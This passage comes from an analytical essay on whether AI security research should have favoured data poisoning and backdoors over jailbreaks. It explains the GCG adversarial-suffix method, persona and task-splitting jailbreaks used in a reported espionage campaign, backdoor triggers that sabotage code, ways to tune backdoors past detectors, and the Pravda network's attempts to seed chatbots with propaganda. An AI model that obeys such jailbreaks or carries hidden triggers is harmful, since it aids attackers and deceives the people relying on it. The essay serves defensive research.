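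A probe built from a single pair of answers reached an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning it would score a randomly chosen prompt that set off the backdoor higher than a randomly chosen safe prompt 99.3% of the time. The probe was built without information about the trigger or the insecure code. It did not separate the two kinds of prompt in a clean model.

But the result was suspiciously easy to get, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The researchers found that the difference between triggered and untriggered coding prompts dominated the model's internal activity, so many methods would have found that difference. They suggest that this may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoors. A forum discussion of *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* points to later evidence that simple probes don't generalise to deception that nobody intended to train.

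This objection is weaker for poisoning than for deception that arises on its own, because a poisoner, like the researchers, inserts the backdoor deliberately. It still partly applies, because the researchers used intensive fine-tuning, and an outsider's few web pages might leave a fainter signal. An attacker who controls the training could also try to hide the signal from a known probe.

Even a good probe would raise mostly false alarms if the trigger were rare. Suppose Marlowe Freight's name appears in one coding request per million, and the probe catches every such request but also flags 0.1% of the others. The developer would get about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. If the probe ran only on Marlowe's own requests, most of its alarms would be real.

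A probe might also detect the trigger without showing how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched language when they saw a trigger. Internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those features didn't necessarily control the behaviour. The researchers could suppress the switch by removing certain other features, though they already knew the trigger and could use it to find those features.

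### Limiting what an agent can do

An agent's operator can also reduce the damage without detecting the attack. The command that Hu and colleagues planted fetched a program from the attacker's address, so it would fail if the agent could reach only approved addresses. Zhan and colleagues' backdoor sent a file of passwords to the attacker, which an agent can't do if it has no access to the file. These conclusions are based on how the attacks work, not on measured success rates, but they hold whatever the trigger is. The same restrictions also limit prompt injection, so the operator doesn't need a separate set for each attack.

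Restrictions fail when the harm is in the work the agent is supposed to do. The Marlowe assistant does nothing forbidden when it writes the code its users asked for and leaves out a check. The company would have to review and test the code as if a stranger had written it. This would also catch honest mistakes, but it would use up some of the time the assistant saved.

### How far to trust the published results

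Researchers have developed many backdoor defences but have mostly tested them under easy conditions. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on these defences from 2018 to 2025, mostly about images. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which are small sets of handwritten digits and tiny photographs. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much harder set with 1,000 categories. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers almost never test against an attacker who knows the defence, but by their own count 58% of the papers considered such an attacker.

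They then ran 16 of the defences against five attacks, in more than 3,000 experiments. On ImageNet-1K, only one defence, which screens the data before training, stopped the backdoors and kept the classifier accurate. The others either let the attack through or badly damaged the model. Fewer than 5% of the 183 papers covered defences that work before training or combine stages, while nearly 60% covered defences applied to a finished model.

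One success among image classifiers is not much to generalise from, but it suggests that the number of defence papers is a poor guide to how much protection they provide, and that researchers may have put the least work into the most useful stage. However, someone who downloads a finished model can't screen its training data.

### Does moving second help the defender?

The argument that poisoning favours the defender works best for a developer who has kept all the training data. If a better detector appears in 2028, the developer can run it on data collected in 2026, and the attacker can't go back and revise the documents. Once someone discovers a trigger, the developer can usually search the data for it and find the rest of the poison in an afternoon. (Indirect poison, which never mentions the trigger, is an exception.)

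An attacker who controls the training can run every public detector on the backdoored model and release it only when it passes. Someone who only plants web pages can't test the result on the developer's model, but can still read about existing filters and write pages designed to get past them.

The Marlowe attack is harder to detect. Its 300 documents look ordinary, the model may not have memorised them well enough to reproduce them, and random tests would almost certainly miss the trigger. A defender who finds nothing can't tell when to stop looking because, as Haselhorst and colleagues put it, "a clean result is not a proof of absence". For strange-looking poison, "somewhat defense-favored" seems about right. Nobody has yet demonstrated an inspection that would make that description true for a few ordinary-looking documents with an unknown trigger, although no one has shown that so few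 documents can plant such a backdoor either.

### Compared with jailbreak defences

Jailbreak defences are also incomplete, and Rando attributes most of their progress to filters and other components around the models. But a developer can test whether those components help by running known jailbreaks before and after a change, and users supply new jailbreaks every day once a model is public.

Researchers working on backdoor defences get almost none of this feedback. Real attacks are rare or go unnoticed, so researchers test on backdoors they made themselves, and a method can look excellent for years before somebody tests it on a harder backdoor. Another detector tested on the same few backdoors would probably have added little safety. Extra effort would have achieved more if it had gone into screening data before training and building realistic tests, such as putting ordinary-looking poison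 through a real training pipeline.

Finding another variant of a known jailbreak would also have added little safety, so work on data screening looks like a better use of a researcher's time. It's harder to say whether data screening would have been more useful than work on jailbreak defences, where progress is easier to measure and reaches users sooner. Restricting what agents can do avoids much of this choice, because it limits the damage a hijacked agent can do whether the attacker poisoned its training data through a web page or used a prompt injection later.

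## Was the focus on jailbreaks reasonable at the time?

The case for researching data screening rather than another jailbreak variant rests largely on experimental results that researchers didn't have in 2023. They also had almost no record of real poisoning or jailbreak attacks.

### Why jailbreak research grew

From November 2022, anyone could test ChatGPT through a free chat window. OpenAI had trained it to refuse certain requests, so a user who got it to answer one had found a visible failure and could post it online the same day. At first this took patience and imagination, because people had to invent scenarios that misled the model, and these tricks tended to be brittle. Researchers who tried to automate the search for such tricks had trouble getting reliable attacks.

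That changed in July 2023. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG, the automated method that Rando says people still use to test defences. It leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, after it. The search looks for the suffix that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p(\text{agreeable opening}\mid\text{request, suffix})$$

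so that the model becomes as likely as possible to start its answer by agreeing. A model that has started this way usually goes on to give the rest. The search is difficult because a token can't change gradually, as the brightness of a pixel can. GCG uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens at every position, tries a random batch of them, keeps the best one and repeats. Zou and colleagues ran it on many requests and several open models at once, to find a single suffix that worked on all of them.

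GCG got Vicuna, an open chatbot, to produce the exact harmful target text in 88 of 100 cases, compared with 25 for the best earlier method. The suffixes also worked on commercial models that had not been used to find them, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Claude. Zou and colleagues released their code, so other groups could run the attack on available models and try to improve its success rate.

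Poisoning was less convenient to study than jailbreaks, which researchers could test on models that somebody else had already trained. For the Souly study, Anthropic and its partners pretrained 72 models. This took about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or roughly 20 years on a single Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed.

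These facts explain why jailbreak research grew, but most of them don't justify it. Free access to chat models and an easy way to score attacks would have attracted papers even if jailbreaks had been harmless. The research was better justified by the millions of people already using these models, by developers' ability to act on a report within days, and by the transfer results, which showed that anyone with an open model could develop attacks on closed ones. Low cost is also a partial justification, because the same budget produces more results, provided that they are worth having.

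The paper by Zou and colleagues, which did most to automate jailbreaking, also contained a case for redirecting some of the effort spent on jailbreaks. Attacks that make small changes to images still worked after years of research, and hardly anyone used the best defences, because they were slow, made models less accurate and usually stopped only a narrow class of attack. If language models followed the same pattern, patching finished models might never be enough, and Zou and colleagues suggested considering "rigorous wholesale alternatives". That suggestion pointed towards different ways of building models, though, and not particularly towards work on poisoning.

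### Attacks through prompts

The best-documented serious case dates from September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps.

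Claude's training should have made it refuse. The attackers got around this by pretending to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, also records that the group used crafted prompts and personas to bypass the model's guardrails. This was a jailbreak, though much simpler than an optimised suffix.

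Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One actor, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, many connected with Ukraine's government or with military drones. It also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority. When security software detected its malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it evaded detection. In most of the cyber cases, the AI carried out or coordinated the attack instead of just giving advice.

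This record is limited because Anthropic can see only the use of its own models, chose the most notable cases, and doesn't establish for each one that the attacker needed a jailbreak. A model would do some of the work, such as setting up a server, for anyone. The cases also came too late to influence anyone's choice of research topic in 2023.

They also don't show that the typical jailbreak paper was useful. In the 2025 campaign, the attackers used role-play to get past the model's training and were eventually detected because of their sustained activity. That supports research on monitoring accounts and on recognising harmful projects split into innocent-looking pieces. It gives much less support to a paper that raises the success rate of a known suffix attack by five percentage points.

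### The Pravda network

The most prominent suspected case of poisoning is a group of pro-Russian websites called the Pravda network. It has about 150 sites, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. They mostly republish material from Russian state media and similar sources. Many researchers think the articles are intended for AI systems, and they call this tactic "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow whom the monitoring company NewsGuard links to Russian disinformation, told a conference that the more varied such information is, "the more it influences the training and the future AI", according to the technology news site The Decoder.

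In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the Russian network's false claims in about a third of their answers to relevant questions. The Alliance for Securing Democracy says that the network's articles enter the chatbots' training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) also refers to training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard statement it quotes refers to "retrieved data", which normally means pages that a chatbot finds by searching the web while it answers.

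If false claims reach a chatbot only through search, they are a prompt-level problem, close to prompt injection but without the hidden instructions. A developer can remove a bad site from the chatbot's search results in an afternoon, while a false claim learned in training may need further training to correct.

Researchers soon challenged the figure of one third. For the peer-reviewed audit *LLMs grooming or data voids*, they asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims. They asked each question more than once, from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. They blame "data voids", obscure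 topics on which a search finds few reliable sources. Almost all of the 34 answers that cited Pravda came from very specific questions, although about a quarter of the test questions were broad.

However, a data void and deliberate manipulation can occur together, because a propagandist who wants to be cited has good reason to write about subjects that nobody else covers. The audit shows that users rarely encountered the network's claims, which is reassuring, but it can't rule out that the network was trying to get them cited.

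More recent evidence also points to search, though not to data voids. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, against 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, which the data-void explanation wouldn't predict. The rate didn't rise before the election either, so the researchers mainly blame the way the assistants choose sources.

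### Did propaganda enter the training data?

Counting citations can't show what a model learned in training, because models don't cite their training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked at training data directly and reports that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The network's articles may also reach training data through Wikipedia, since DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had used the network's sites as sources.

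A model does not necessarily absorb text that appears in a web crawl. DFRLab tested what Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had absorbed by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it continued the article word for word. The model reproduced almost all of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model did not reproduce text from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Most of the pages archived from a pro-Chinese network were empty, because their text loaded only when a browser ran a script.

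The test couldn't cover Pravda, because the model's knowledge ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later. DFRLab nevertheless concludes that training data "has already been compromised" and that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models, which goes further than its evidence. The memorised article came from RT, which publishes openly for human readers, so it shows that propaganda gets into training data but not that a campaign aimed at AI has worked. A model that can recite an article may still describe it as false. The Pravda sites also mostly republish other people's text, so developers would probably discard many of their pages when removing duplicates. Running the same test on a large open model with a later cut-off would help to settle the dispute.

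The strongest evidence of political influence through training concerns ordinary state media. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies, including a search of CulturaX, an open training corpus. In that corpus, 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language total, matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, about 41 times the match rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched.

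They then continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on such documents. After only 6,400 of them, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original model in nearly 80% of comparisons when the prompts were in Chinese. The effect carried over to other languages. Commercial models' behaviour fits this result. Human judges who didn't know which answer was which rated their Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China's institutions and leaders than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons.

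So governments do influence models through training data, without any trigger. It is less clear whether this counts as poisoning, because governments controlled their media long before chatbots existed, and the effect on models may be a by-product. Waight and colleagues point out that states now have more reason to influence models on purpose. The experiment also added its documents in high concentration at the end of training, so 6,400 documents may not be enough when scattered through a full corpus.

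### Activists and pranksters

Other people say openly that they want to corrupt AI systems. Futurism describes Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026 to trick AI companies' crawlers into collecting data that damages their models. Nobody seems to have shown that it has affected a model. A Reddit group with similar aims, founded the same month, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

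The Reddit group had one visible success in June 2026, when the search engine DuckDuckGo displayed an AI-written summary saying that President Trump had died of rabies, a false story related to one the group had been spreading. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributes the error partly to the activists and partly to the AI combining several sources poorly. DuckDuckGo's AI tools run on models from other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, but nothing about the incident suggests that the story had entered any of those models' weights.

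News reports often confuse poisoning a model's training data with planting text that a chatbot finds by searching. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a reporter who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that falsely named the reporter as the best hot-dog eater in technology journalism. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Developers don't crawl the web, train a model and release it in a day, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching. Such cases show how easily AI products repeat claims from an unvetted web page, but they count as prompt-level attacks.

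### Has an outsider's backdoor ever been confirmed?

No one seems to have publicly confirmed that an outsider has planted a working backdoor in a widely used model. The documented attacks on model-sharing sites relied on malicious files and templates instead of learned behaviour. On the public record from 2023 to 2026, prompt-level attacks therefore did far more harm.

Defenders of poisoning research can reply that a good backdoor stays hidden. The strength of this reply depends on how likely someone would have been to notice one. If a backdoor would have come to light by now with probability $d$, the lack of any reports multiplies the odds that one exists by $1-d$. When $d$ is 10%, the lack of reports is hardly evidence, but when $d$ is 90%, it cuts the odds to a tenth of what they were.

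The probability $d$ depends largely on how often the attacker uses the backdoor. Suppose each use has a 1% chance of leading someone to discover it. After $k$ independent uses, the chance of discovery is

$$d=1-0.99^k$$

which is about 10% for ten uses and over 99% for 500. An attacker who used a backdoor to rob thousands of companies would probably have been caught. One who sabotaged only Marlowe Freight's code could easily have escaped notice, because the programmers would have found an ordinary-looking mistake and fixed it.

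The lack of confirmed cases is decent evidence against widespread criminal use of backdoors and weak evidence against a few targeted ones. But the fact that backdoors can go undetected isn't a positive reason to think that hidden ones exist, because the same is true of any attack that leaves no trace, including a jailbreak of a downloaded model on someone's own computer, where no company can see the conversation.

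### The argument that priorities were wrong

Since the record doesn't settle the matter, the case against the earlier priorities has to rest on an argument with several premises:

1. Outsiders could feasibly poison a language model.
2. A poisoned model could cause serious harm.
3. Researchers could have known this by 2023.
4. More work on poisoning would have reduced the danger.
5. Jailbreak research was the right place to take that effort from.

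The claim that researchers chose badly in 2023 depends on all five of these, but someone who rejects any one of them can still think that poisoning deserves more work today.

### Was poisoning feasible?

He and colleagues are the main sceptics. They sorted poisoning papers by their assumptions about the attacker and found that most assumed the attacker could add or change training data. They argue that real attackers face three obstacles. Developers control what data they collect and often keep it private. They also clean it, as Meta did for its Llama models with safety filters, text cleaning and quality scoring. Finally, they train in several stages, so poison in the instruction data, for instance, may fade when the developer trains on human preferences. Users of the finished model can also weaken the attack, for example by putting clean worked examples in the prompt.

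Later experiments have weakened the objection about multiple training stages, since Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived full post-training, although it required poisoning 0.1% of the corpus. The objection about data cleaning was always weaker than it looks, because quality filters don't test for honesty. Carlini and colleagues found a real way into web-scale datasets, and He and colleagues accept this but complain that too few papers did the same. They ask for attacks that get past real data collection and last through the later training stages.

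Souly and colleagues partly agree, since they think access held attackers back more than the number of documents did. That is right for an attacker whose documents are guaranteed to enter the data, but less convincing for a spammer whose documents each have a small chance $p$ of getting in. The spammer has to post about $k/p$ documents to land $k$, so reducing $k$ from 155,000 to 250 divides the number of posts needed by 620, whatever $p$ is.

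AIhub's *What is AI poisoning* (2025) goes too far in the other direction when it says researchers have shown that poisoning is practical "in real-world settings". Each step of an outsider's attack looks feasible, but nobody has publicly demonstrated the whole sequence for a harmful backdoor.

### Could it have caused serious harm?

In principle, poisoning clearly could cause serious harm, from bad medical advice to the seizure of power in Forethought's scenario. But these harms depend on what people let models do. In early 2023, most users asked a chatbot for text and then decided what to do with it. A planted falsehood could mislead them, but the model could not run a command on their computers. Jailbreaks could also do only limited harm at the time, since their output was often a worse version of something already on the web. So a low estimate of the harm from poisoning in 2023 does not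 justify having focused on jailbreaks instead. If anything, poisoning was less likely to happen but could do more harm in the worst case.

### What could researchers have known by 2023?

They could have known a good deal about poisoning and backdoors. By the end of that year, researchers had published targeted attacks on code-completion models, a cheap way to alter web datasets, and backdoors created with 100 poisoned instruction examples, and had warned in general terms about uncurated training data.

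Researchers in 2023 did not know whether larger models needed proportionally more poisoned data, or whether a backdoor planted during pretraining would survive post-training. The first studies to test these questions directly came out in 2024 and 2025, so it would be unfair to criticise earlier researchers for ignoring the results.

But they could have run the experiment. The two smaller model sizes in the Souly study were enough to suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. The amount of clean text varied more than thirteenfold across those runs. By the same estimate as before, the runs took about 7% of the study's computing power, or roughly 12,000 hours on an H100. That is expensive for a university group, but a large AI company or a generous funder could easily have afforded it in 2023. A result from small models would have been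 less persuasive, but it would have been a good reason to pay for tests on larger ones.

The strongest argument against the earlier priorities seems to be that a modest sum would have reduced the uncertainty two years sooner. That uncertainty was large and affected how every developer should think about web data. This criticism applies mostly to the organisations that had the computing power. Academics who worked on jailbreaks because they could afford nothing else made a reasonable choice.

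### Would more work have helped?

Some earlier work on data poisoning would probably have made a difference. One paper by Carlini and colleagues led the maintainers of six image datasets to add hashes. Earlier work on screening pretraining data might have had a similar effect, since few researchers were doing it.

More papers on backdoors in sentiment classifiers would have achieved less. He et al. similarly criticize many studies for applying methods designed for older systems to language models without allowing for the longer training process. Some questions also had to wait. For example, it is difficult to study a backdoor in a command-line agent before small models can work as agents.

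Screening training data also has limits. An abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) describes "inductive backdoors", in which neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears in the training data. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film came out, it adopted the goals of the evil Terminator, apparently because of what it had already learned about the films. A filter for harmful text would have nothing to remove. The researchers chose the fine-tuning dataset, so the result doesn't show that someone poisoning web data could do the same, but it suggests that a few more years of research would not have solved the problem.

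### Was jailbreak research the right place to cut?

Real attackers use jailbreaks, and developers still want help with them. In 2026 Anthropic invited security researchers to report ways of getting its Claude Fable 5 model to assist with cyberattacks. It also observed that developers and governments have no agreed scale for how severe a jailbreak is. The lack of a scale after more than 500 papers is surprising, and it supports Rando's complaint about the field.

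Only a small amount of effort needed to shift from jailbreaks to poisoning pretraining. By the earlier estimates, CryptoAILab's list contains 8 to 35 papers on poisoning pretraining and 530 on jailbreaks. If 20 of the jailbreak papers had been about poisoning pretraining instead, jailbreak research would have shrunk by less than 4%, while research on poisoning pretraining would have grown by at least half and perhaps more than tripled. This exchange is unrealistic without extra funding, because research on poisoning pretraining costs more. Still, one can consistently think that the general focus on jailbreaks was sensible and that the last few dozen papers were a poor use of time.

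In 2023, a researcher who wanted to leave jailbreaks for something more neglected and more urgent could reasonably have chosen prompt injection before poisoning. Prompt injection had only 14 papers on the same list in mid-2024, it harms innocent users, and outsiders can carry it out today.

### How agents change the stakes

An agent can act on a bad answer, which makes every kind of attack worse. The 2025 espionage campaign would have been far less effective with a chatbot that could only give advice. A backdoor that once made a model write a false sentence can now make an agent run a program or send out a file of passwords.

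Agents read web pages, emails and files all day, which may favour prompt-level attackers in the short term. The hot-dog experiment suggests that a planted page can reach a chatbot within a day, whereas a poisoner has to wait for a crawl, a training run and a release. He and colleagues also point to agents that store records of past work. An attacker may be able to add a malicious record using only ordinary queries, and that record can then influence later tasks. They class this as poisoning, but it needs no access to training and has more in common with prompt injection.

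In the longer term, the advantage could shift from prompt injections to backdoors. A prompt injection has to reach each victim's agent, and the victim's company can filter what the agent reads. A backdoor in a popular model is already inside every agent built on it, and a trigger such as a company's name can come up without the attacker sending it. Agents could also do much of the work of poisoning. The Russian-linked group in Anthropic's 2026 report had AI workflows that chose and registered domain names and set up the servers behind them. Someone could use similar tools to publish thousands of plausible pages for crawlers to find.

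Both changes strengthen the case for poisoning research now much more than they strengthen the complaint about 2023. Few people were running agents with access to company files and passwords then, and many researchers would have disputed a forecast that such agents would become common within three years.
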